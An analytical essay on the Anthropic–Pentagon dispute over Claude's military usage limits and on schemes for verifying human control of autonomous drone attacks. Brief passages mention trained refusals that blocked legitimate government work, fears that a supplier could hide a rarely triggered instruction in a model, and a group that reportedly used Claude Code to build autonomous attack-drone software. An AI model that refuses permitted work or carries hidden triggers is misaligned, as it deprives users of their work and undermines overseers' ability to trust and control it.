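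The other incident followed the American operation of 3 January 2026 to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir, Maven's maker, about Claude's role in the operation. *In Claude We Trust?*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position, cites reports that Anthropic had not known of this use. Anthropic then told the Pentagon that it had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the use. If the reports are right, Anthropic learned only indirectly how the military had used its product, and the Pentagon then cited the concerns it had raised as a reason for distrust.

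On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

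### The designation and the lawsuits

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws that let the government keep risky technology out of its systems. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because challenges under one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can be heard only by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

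In the other case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case covers only the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

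Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on differences between the laws. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply-chain risk, even if its motives are good.

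Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the Act targets "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any replacement supplier would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The Act's wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which supports the majority. But "otherwise" suggests that manipulation should resemble the acts listed before it, and a published usage policy does not look much like sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the threat suggested a different reading.

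### Why the courts saw the same model differently

The judges agreed more about the technology than their conclusions suggest. Judge Lin focused on models that Anthropic had already delivered, which it cannot alter or switch off. The D.C. Circuit majority also considered future versions. When Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch, the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Both descriptions are accurate, so a supplier cannot stop an operation already under way but has considerable influence over the models the military will use later.

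Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The incident that government lawyers repeatedly raised before Lin involved users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who had the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in combat, but it does show that trained refusals can block legitimate work.

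On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 Act stays in place.

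Neither ruling lets a supplier impose a limit on the Pentagon. Even Lin stressed that the department may choose whatever AI vendor it likes. If Anthropic won everything it asked for, it could refuse a contract term without being punished beyond losing the contract, but the Pentagon could still buy another company's model for the same purpose.

### Claude in the Iran war

The war on Iran began the day after Trump's ban, but the phase-out allowed the military to keep using Claude inside Maven. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military acknowledged using AI and said people made the final decisions. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to the "active military conflict" when it refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

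There is no reliable public account of what Claude contributed to any particular strike. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, so it could not have found out from its own systems whether anyone had used Claude to prepare the attack on the school in Minab.

Knowing how Claude was used might not have helped Anthropic, because its terms probably allowed that use. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but in Maven a person formally approves each target. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei proudly listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's uses of Claude. An officer who approved a target in seconds, using a database entry years out of date, would still have complied with the letter of Anthropic's restriction.

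A term meant to prevent nominal supervision would have to be quite different and might require a satellite image from the past month for every building, or a minimum time for each review. Such a term would address what reportedly went wrong in Gaza and Iran, but the supplier would need to see individual target files to enforce it, and no army is likely to allow that. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the main danger in the Pentagon's demands is that flexible policies erode human judgment in ways that are hard to see, rather than that the demands cross obvious legal lines. Anthropic's two prohibitions did little to address that danger.

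### The clause against switching models off

Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, requires agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026)). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes the rule as banning such changes without the government's prior approval. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

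The ban on disabling models would have changed little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic already lacked that ability. The words "prevent use" could matter more. A refusal prevents a use of the model, so an official could read the clause as a ban on trained refusals, the one safeguard that works on a classified network without the customer's help. That would be an aggressive reading, since the Pentagon presumably doesn't want a general-purpose model to tell any employee who asks how to make a nerve agent. A supplier could also remove a refusal for particular users instead of for everyone.

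### OpenAI and the other suppliers

OpenAI replaced Anthropic as a supplier (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026)), announcing its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to a leaked memo that Lin's order summarises, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the "safety layer" in the agreement was "safety theater". Amodei had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his claim needs better support than one angry memo. The Pentagon has also signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

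A useful test of any such agreement is whether it forbids something that law and Pentagon policy allow. One contract might ban autonomous weapons outright, while another bans them only where law or policy requires human control. Only the second would let a weapon that had passed the senior review choose its own targets. If the Pentagon relaxed Directive 3000.09, the second ban would also become weaker, even though the contract's wording had not changed.

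Technical conditions can limit military use more effectively than contract wording. If a supplier insists that its model run only in a data centre, with a filter that its own staff control, it may be able to block a forbidden use. The data-centre requirement would also prevent a drone that has lost its link from using the model. But it would do little to stop analysts from using the model to prepare target lists, because they work in offices with good connections.

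Having several suppliers makes each one easier to replace. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had raised the same concerns. Employees of two of those vendors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon would find it much harder to avoid a contract term that every leading supplier insisted on, but each company can win business by dropping the term first.

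### Who should decide?

The case for the government starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company may change its terms to please investors or a foreign market. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned similarly that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

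This argument is convincing against a company that wants to approve individual operations, but weaker against a limit that the buyer accepted in the contract. Anthropic's limits barred the United States from using Claude in autonomous weapons but left it free to build them without Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Voters also cannot hold a government to account for a use of AI that they never hear about.

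A more practical fear is that a tool will fail in the middle of an operation. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A commander who depends on a model to plan a rescue needs to know that it will work that night. The Pentagon can reduce this risk by testing. If a model refused one legitimate request in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in a trial of 5,000 realistic requests would be more than 99 per cent. Michael also feared that a supplier could hide an instruction designed to activate only in rare circumstances. Testing is much less likely to find such an instruction, but this is true of every supplier's models, including those of companies that accept "any lawful use".

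A contract can also treat continuity of service separately from usage limits. For example, it could forbid autonomous weapons and still guarantee that the model keeps running for a year after any dispute. The supplier would give up the power to withdraw the model suddenly but keep its right to sue or to withhold the next version. According to the public record, a similar arrangement already existed with Claude Gov.

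The best argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise. A developer that has seen its model misread thousands of images has reason to object to its use in a missile. The military knows more about the missile and the battlefield, so neither can judge the whole system alone. The supplier's warnings are especially valuable while the Pentagon is trying to shrink its own test office. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in court, so the dispute was not simply between the military and engineers.

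A company's willingness to refuse is still a fragile safeguard. Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions, and it told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Few boards would accept such a loss for a term they cannot enforce. If the country wants a person to choose every target, Congress could require that by law, and contracts permitting "any lawful use" would then exclude targeting by AI alone, whichever company supplied the system.

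### Terms that nobody can monitor

As with rules between enemies, a contract term that is hard to monitor deters a breach only if getting caught would have very serious consequences. The prospect of losing Anthropic might have been enough when it was the only AI company approved for classified work, but with several suppliers it almost certainly isn't.

But armies do not make every decision by this kind of calculation. Pentagon lawyers read contracts, and many officers will follow a term because the department signed it. Developing a new weapon also involves engineers, test reports and budget requests, so dozens of people at several companies might notice if it used a model whose terms forbid that. A contractual ban on autonomous weapons could therefore be effective during peacetime development. It would be weaker in a war, when a small team might connect a general-purpose model to existing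 drone software within days and classify the result.

The Pentagon went to great lengths to remove two sentences that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, which is some evidence that the terms mattered. Officials may have expected their own lawyers to hold them to those sentences, or they may have objected on principle to a company setting any conditions. The public record fits either explanation.

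An inspector with a security clearance, from outside the chain of command, could do the monitoring instead of the supplier. Claude Gov already records risk scores for prompts, so the inspector could check the high-scoring ones for signs of a forbidden use. The inspector could then tell Anthropic whether the Pentagon had kept to the terms, without revealing any secrets. The Pentagon would have to agree to this, and so far it has been asking suppliers for fewer conditions.

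## How could a state prove that a person controlled an attack?

An inspector who examines a drone before a war learns little about whether a pilot or the software will choose its targets, because the airframe, camera and computer can be identical in either case.

No instrument can detect from outside whether a drone's software will wait for a pilot's command. Nuclear inspectors once had a problem that looks similar, but an instrument could solve theirs. The Soviet Union's SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, and a treaty banned only the SS-20. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads.

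Reading the software instead would not help much. Even clearly written code can be hard to interpret, and a state could obscure or encrypt it (Gubrud 2014, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*). Armies would also refuse to show it. Even if they agreed and the code contained no autonomous attack mode, they could upload a different version soon after the inspector left (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* finds a similar problem in legal reviews of weapons, where reviewers have generally assumed that software stays the same once a weapon is in service.

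A vehicle's hardware can't prove that a person controls it. A vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a communications link is probably meant to operate alone, but one with both may still be able to. A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check than a rule requiring human control, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts. Altmann accepts that it is too late for such a ban, since around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024.

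Inspectors and intelligence agencies may still notice a large development programme. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. This is less reassuring now that small teams can work with cheap parts and AI coding tools, although those tools can also leave records. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a Russian group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to write and test software for a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). Such records can show that someone tried to build a weapon, but not who chose the target in a particular attack.

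### Sealing a record of every attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed checking attacks after they happen. A treaty would require a person to select each target and order each attack, with a narrow exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells. Armies would keep records to prove they had complied.

The scheme relies on hash codes, which are short numbers computed from files. Changing a file in any way gives a completely different code. With SHA-256, a common method, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a code that begins d7a8fbb3. If a full stop is added, the code begins ef537f25. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its code, so an army can hand over the code without revealing what the video shows.

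With Altmann's later additions, the scheme works like this:

1. The control console records the video and other data shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, and every command. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be on physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The army saves the part from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to attack. It keeps this record itself.
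3. A "glass box" on the console computes the record's hash code and stores it with the time of the command. The name reflects the fact that the box's hardware and software are public.
4. A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot or missile launch. It stores the time and a hash code of the weapon's own data.
5. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its code and time stamp to the weapon's box. If they arrive, the two were in contact. The console's time stamp must also be earlier than the weapon's, since otherwise the command could not have caused the shot.
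6. Inspectors periodically download the codes and times from both boxes, or the army transmits them over a secure channel.
7. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the inspecting body asks for the original records of some attacks. It picks them at random or because something looked suspicious. By then the information should no longer help the enemy.
8. The inspecting body computes the hash codes again. If they match the stored ones, nobody has altered the records since the boxes sealed them, and examiners can watch the video to see what the operator did.

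Altmann argues that the technology is not a big hurdle, since armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks routinely and hashing software is widely used. Storage would be cheap. A minute of modest-quality video from two cameras takes up about 30 megabytes, so records of two million attacks, roughly one for every drone Ukraine built in 2024, would fit on a few large hard drives. Altmann also considers the cost of the boxes negligible compared with that of the weapons, which is plausible for a large reusable drone but less so for a small single-use one.

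### One attack, step by step

Suppose a drone that drops bombs and flies home finds a truck carrying a rocket launcher. The pilot selects the truck at 10:15:20 and presses the attack button at 10:15:24. The box on the console stores that time, and the box on the drone records the bomb's release at 10:15:25. The console's code reaches the drone a second later. Inspectors download everything in March.

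In October, witnesses allege that the truck was carrying refugees and that software attacked it without any human decision. The inspecting body requests the record, and the hash codes match. The video shows a launcher on the truck and a pilot selecting it, which clears the army of both charges. If someone had replaced the blurred original with a more convincing video in April, the codes would not match.

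False accusations make it harder for enemies to keep a rule. A sealed record lets the accused side answer such accusations without publishing its tactics, which gives an honest army a reason to take part.

Now suppose the pilot attacks the truck with an FPV drone that explodes on impact, so there is no box to recover. Altmann proposes that just before the attack, the drone send its data to the control station, which would compute and store both hash codes. But a drone with terminal guidance may lose its link before then. If the pilot locks on from a kilometre away and jamming cuts the link six seconds later, the drone flies another 30 seconds without sending anything. The record proves that the pilot chose the truck, but not that the drone stayed locked on to it, because both codes would still match if the drone had hit a bus.

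If investigators could reach the place of impact, they could compare it with the target in the video. The records cannot replace that comparison. Both hash codes also now come from the same console, so the second is no longer an independent check on the first. Altmann acknowledges that rules for weapons that destroy themselves still need to be worked out. These weapons are a large part of the problem because so many drones in Ukraine are of this kind.

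### How an army could cheat

Altmann wrote in 2024 that the scheme needed development and testing, and that cheating needed systematic study. Nobody appears to have published a working prototype for weapons since. Developers have built recorders for civilian AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer, and these recorders share some of the scheme's weaknesses.

The simplest way to cheat is to use a weapon that has no box. Gubrud and Altmann would require armies to register every remotely operated weapon, so that an unregistered one would be evidence of a violation. Registration could work for large drones that operate from airfields, but would be much harder to enforce for small drones that soldiers can assemble near the front. The two physicists offer no specific remedy for small drones.

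An army could also fake human control by having a soldier sit at the console and press buttons for the camera while software picks the target and fires. The identity keys don't prevent this, because the army issues them. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for civilian AI agents, acknowledges the same limit in its own signatures, since whoever controls the list of trusted keys decides which key counts as which person. Inspectors could catch a careless fraud by comparing the records with duty rosters or looking for consoles that launch more attacks than one person could handle, but these checks would miss a carefully planned one.

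An army could make a staged command look real by setting a clock wrong. Suppose a weapon fires by itself at 10:15:20 and the soldier presses the button three seconds later. If the weapon's clock is set five seconds fast, the records will show the shot coming after the command. Ordinary drift could also put the events in the wrong order, since a cheap quartz clock may drift by almost a minute in a month. Gubrud and Altmann would have inspectors check the boxes regularly. It would also help if the two boxes compared clocks before each flight. If the console also sent its hash codes to the inspecting body at once, the army would have minutes rather than months to invent a record.

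It is harder to prove that the record was accurate to begin with. A hash code proves that nobody changed the file after the box sealed it, but the file comes from the army's own console, so the box would also seal a fake video if the army supplied one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares this kind of record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because someone other than the crew builds and seals it, and an independent investigator opens it. The glass boxes have some of that independence, but the cameras and the console don't. An inspecting body could supply sealed cameras, although an army may not want foreign equipment filming its pilots.

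Someone could also tamper with the boxes. Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on how to detect tampering, and *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) still describes it as an open problem. Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors mostly tested whether their neutron detectors responded to a known source and did little to check whether anyone had altered the software inside. Publishing the glass box's design helps, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the box they are inspecting matches the design.

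### Lost links and hurried approvals

Jamming can make a genuine record look suspicious. If the link fails before the console's code reaches the weapon, inspectors cannot confirm that the two were in contact. An army whose links often fail will have thousands of incomplete records, and a dishonest state could hide staged attacks among them.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once drones are jammed and operating alone, no one can verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards. This is a fair description of many attacks, but it is too strong as a general claim, since a drone that fails to explode may still contain its images and code. The article also criticises the latest experts' text from the CCW talks because it leaves a gap for weapons that operate unobserved. After the link fails, the only human control left to check is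 what people decided before launch.

Sealing those earlier decisions would partly solve the problem. Before launch, the console could store a hash of the drone's software and of its mission file, which lists the area, the permitted targets and the expiry time. The army could then not enlarge the area after a bad strike and claim that this had been the plan. But without data from the drone, nobody could prove that it had followed the plan.

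A record can be genuine even when the pilot approved the target without thinking. To prevent this, Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and to hold fire otherwise. Examiners could use the record to check part of this requirement, because they could see the same video as the pilot. If it showed only a few grey dots and a label from the software, the pilot had no independent basis for approval. But examiners could not tell whether a pilot with a clear picture had considered what was in it.

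Questioning the people involved may help show whether a person controlled an attack. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) consider a similar problem with autonomous cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. They argue that officials can easily invent a written assurance, but that a false story is harder to keep up when a legislative committee questions the reviewers behind closed doors. An examiner could likewise ask a pilot what else was on the road and why the attack could not wait. However, Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of their idea in classified oversight, and an honest pilot may not remember one attack among hundreds.

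The scheme also starts recording too late to catch the failures reported in Gaza and Iran. A Tomahawk missile is uncrewed, so the scheme might cover it, but the record would only show someone entering coordinates that a headquarters had approved. An ordinary bomb from a crewed aircraft would probably fall outside the scheme. For these strikes, the inspecting body would need records of how the target got onto the target list.

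The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Adam Schiff introduced in June, would provide some of the evidence. It would require records of target-selection data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, detailed enough for a review after the attack. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets as well as to attack them. It would also forbid drones that have lost their link from selecting new targets. But the bill requires only that the Pentagon's own cleared staff be able to audit the technology, so it would not by itself prove to an enemy that a person controlled an attack.

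### How many records to check

The inspecting body can check a random sample of recorded attacks instead of all of them. If a share *p* of recorded attacks breaks the rule and the body checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent of attacks break the rule, 300 checks give a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of recorded attacks that break the rule | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
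|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the number of attacks, as long as there were many more attacks than checks. At half an hour per record, one examiner could check 300 records in about four working weeks, which is little work for a whole war. The inspecting body must choose the records only after it receives the hash codes. Otherwise the army could prepare good records for the attacks it knew examiners would pick.

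The calculation assumes that examiners recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, they need about 600 checks at the 1 per cent level. Even if 300 random checks of an army's 100,000 attacks found nothing wrong, close to 1,000 violations could still have gone unnoticed.

Random checks are much better at exposing a policy of breaking the rule than a single violation. If 300 of 100,000 attacks are checked, any one violation has a 0.3 per cent chance of being among them. An army that breaks the rule 1,000 times will probably be caught, but a unit that breaks it once almost certainly won't be, unless someone reports it.

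None of this applies to attacks the army never recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nuclear inspectors check whether a country's declarations are both correct and complete. Sampling the records tests only whether they are correct. An army that records 99,000 lawful attacks and hides 1,000 autonomous ones would pass any number of such checks.

To find missing records, inspectors would have to start from the attacks. They could collect 300 strikes documented by photographs, wreckage or hospital reports and ask the army for the record of each. If 1 per cent of all strikes had no record, and the 300 were a fair sample, the chance of finding at least one missing record would again be about 95 per cent. The sample would not be entirely fair, because strikes in towns leave more witnesses than strikes on soldiers in a forest. An army could also deny that a drone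 was its own. The stored codes carry times but not necessarily places. Gubrud mentions places as a possible addition, which would make it much easier to match records to strikes.

### Evidence from outside

Investigators may also find some evidence of who controlled an attack without the army's cooperation. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) lists several signs that software rather than a person chose a target, but most of them are suggestive at best.

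A drone's reaction time alone can't show whether a person chose the target. No pilot could turn a drone towards a vehicle a tenth of a second after the vehicle comes out from under trees, but terminal guidance can correct the drone's course that quickly while following a vehicle a pilot has already selected. Observers would need to know when the drone first detected the vehicle and whether anyone had already locked on to it. A slow reaction doesn't prove that a pilot was in control, since a programmer can add a delay.

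**Swarm size.** One pilot cannot steer hundreds of drones, and Altmann suggests looking for swarms that split into more independent groups than an army could plausibly have operators for. But drones can follow routes that people programmed beforehand, in which case a person may have chosen every target. It is stronger evidence against human control if many drones change their behaviour together when something unexpected happens. Size is weak evidence when the group is small. The Russian drones that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example, came in a group of about six, which six pilots could have controlled.

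Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a recovered drone seems unable to receive commands. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, mentions two kinds of drone that complicate this. Fibre-optic drones receive commands through a cable instead of by radio, so investigators must look for a spool or a cable connection. The other kind flies to coordinates that a person has entered. A working receiver doesn't rule out autonomy either. According to Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the drones in the alleged "Terminator mode" test switched to that mode only after launch.

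**An AI chip** in a drone is weak proof of who chose the target. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the drones in Zaporizhzhia contained its Jetson Orin modules. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But Russia's V2U drone uses the same module to guide its final approach to a target, according to an analyst cited by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. The outlet also reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson computer in an upgraded Geran-2 with improved video streaming, which may mean that a person was watching.

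Kallenborn thinks that if a drone has no AI chip, that is strong evidence it could not act autonomously. This is probably true of drones that must recognise many kinds of object by camera. It is less reliable for simpler weapons. The Israeli Harpy was finding radars by itself decades before anyone sold AI modules, and ordinary cheap computers can now run small recognition programs.

**Intercepted orders.** A recorded order to turn on an autonomous mode could be the clearest evidence, because it would show what commanders intended. But the intelligence service that holds the recording may not want to reveal its methods, and outsiders may suspect a forgery. The wording may also be ambiguous, since soldiers could use "automatic mode" to mean either terminal guidance or a weapon's own search for targets. Kallenborn adds public policies and military doctrine as context, but they are a poor guide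 to secret tests. The alleged Ukrainian test, for example, would have broken Ukraine's official rules.

### Telling terminal guidance from full autonomy

Terminal guidance is the most likely source of false accusations, because a drone using it can look just like a fully autonomous one in the last kilometre. Both kinds may carry a camera, an AI chip and recognition software.

Investigators can better judge whether a pilot chose the target if they know when the drone's link ended. A drone that transmitted video until a kilometre before impact probably had a pilot who chose the target. A drone that sent no radio signal during its whole flight probably did not, unless it was controlled through a cable, though someone may have programmed its target in advance. To establish when the link ended, investigators need radio monitoring along the entire route, and jamming makes weak signals harder to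 detect.

A hypothetical example shows why investigators need several clues together. Suppose they recover 120 drones with AI chips. In 90, the chip steers towards a target that a pilot selects. In 20, it compares the ground with stored images to reach fixed coordinates. Only ten choose their own targets, so a drone with a chip has a one in 12 chance of being fully autonomous. Now suppose that 31 of the drones have no working receiver: all ten autonomous drones, the 20 that fly to fixed coordinates, and one pilot-guided drone whose radio is damaged. Among these, ten out of 31 are autonomous, or about a third. The second clue raises the probability almost fourfold, but an accusation of full autonomy based on both clues would still usually be wrong.

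To get further, investigators need the code. In Zaporizhzhia, air-defence commanders first suspected autonomy because they found Nvidia modules and no antennas. Experts then found terrain images for navigation and a list of target types in the code. The list is much stronger evidence than the hardware, but it is not quite enough, since software that helps a pilot also needs to recognise tanks and trucks. To settle the question, investigators have to establish whether the program could begin an attack without a command, and whether that mode was on during the flight.

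The Ukrainian experts were also lucky that some of the drones failed to explode and that Russia had not encrypted the module. Kallenborn warns that military drones may destroy themselves or protect their data, and a government that expects an investigation has good reason to build them that way. Drones that fail to explode are also not a random sample, because experimental software may have caused the failure. The accusing side usually holds the wreckage, so independent experts would need to examine the original memory. Preferably, someone would first compute a hash code of it at the crash site, so that nobody could add incriminating code later without being detected.

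Sealed records and wreckage would be most useful together. If Russia had taken part in the scheme, an inspecting body could have asked for the record of the attack in Zaporizhzhia. Russia might have replied that a person had picked a particular propane tank before launch and that the drone had only used its camera to find it. A sealed mission file would support that claim if it gave the tank's exact location, and refute it if it listed only the petrol station and a type of object. Without the file, investigators would have only the code from the wreckage and the account of the government that recovered it.

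## What would inspection and enforcement require?

A sealed record or a recovered memory chip helps only if someone has the right to demand it and the authority to act on it. No treaty on autonomous weapons gives anyone that right. After more than a decade of talks, CCW members agreed in November 2026 to keep drafting a text for two more years, without deciding whether it would be binding.

### The November 2026 decision

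In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work by agreeing on "a set of elements" for a future instrument. The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do with them. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the responsible committee, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol would bind the states that joined it.

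Most states backed this plan early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that little of it survived the final night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

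Jurist reports that the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can still block a protocol in 2028.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that Moscow's position was unchanged and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. On 29 October the two countries voted against a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, joined only by Belarus, North Korea and Israel. 163 countries voted in favour and nine abstained.

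China's position was less clear. At the September meeting it welcomed the experts' report, supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all, which left it free to accept a treaty or veto one.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count made midway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

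States also disagree about what they have already accepted. In remarks transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye denied that the experts' references to human control create any new legal standard. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports a similar split over existing law. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that the law of war implicitly requires human control and judgment, while the United States considers them useful guidance. If the American view is right, an inspector who proved that nobody controlled an attack would not thereby have proved a violation.

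### What the draft would let outsiders check

In December 2025 the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) had a complete draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). It would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to achieve this, such as limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. But it provides for no inspectors and would not oblige armies to keep records of attacks or show them to anyone.

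The draft comes closest to inspection and enforcement in a clause under which states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on possible violations. The army would investigate itself, and the clause does not specify who would receive the report. The draft also encourages states to share how they conduct legal reviews of weapons, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and trade secrets.

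The experts revised the draft in June 2026 and adopted their final report on 4 September, according to the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result for the preparatory meeting: a definition, the applicable law, human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention inspections or shared records. Even a short summary would be unlikely to leave out a whole inspection system, though it might omit a minor clause.

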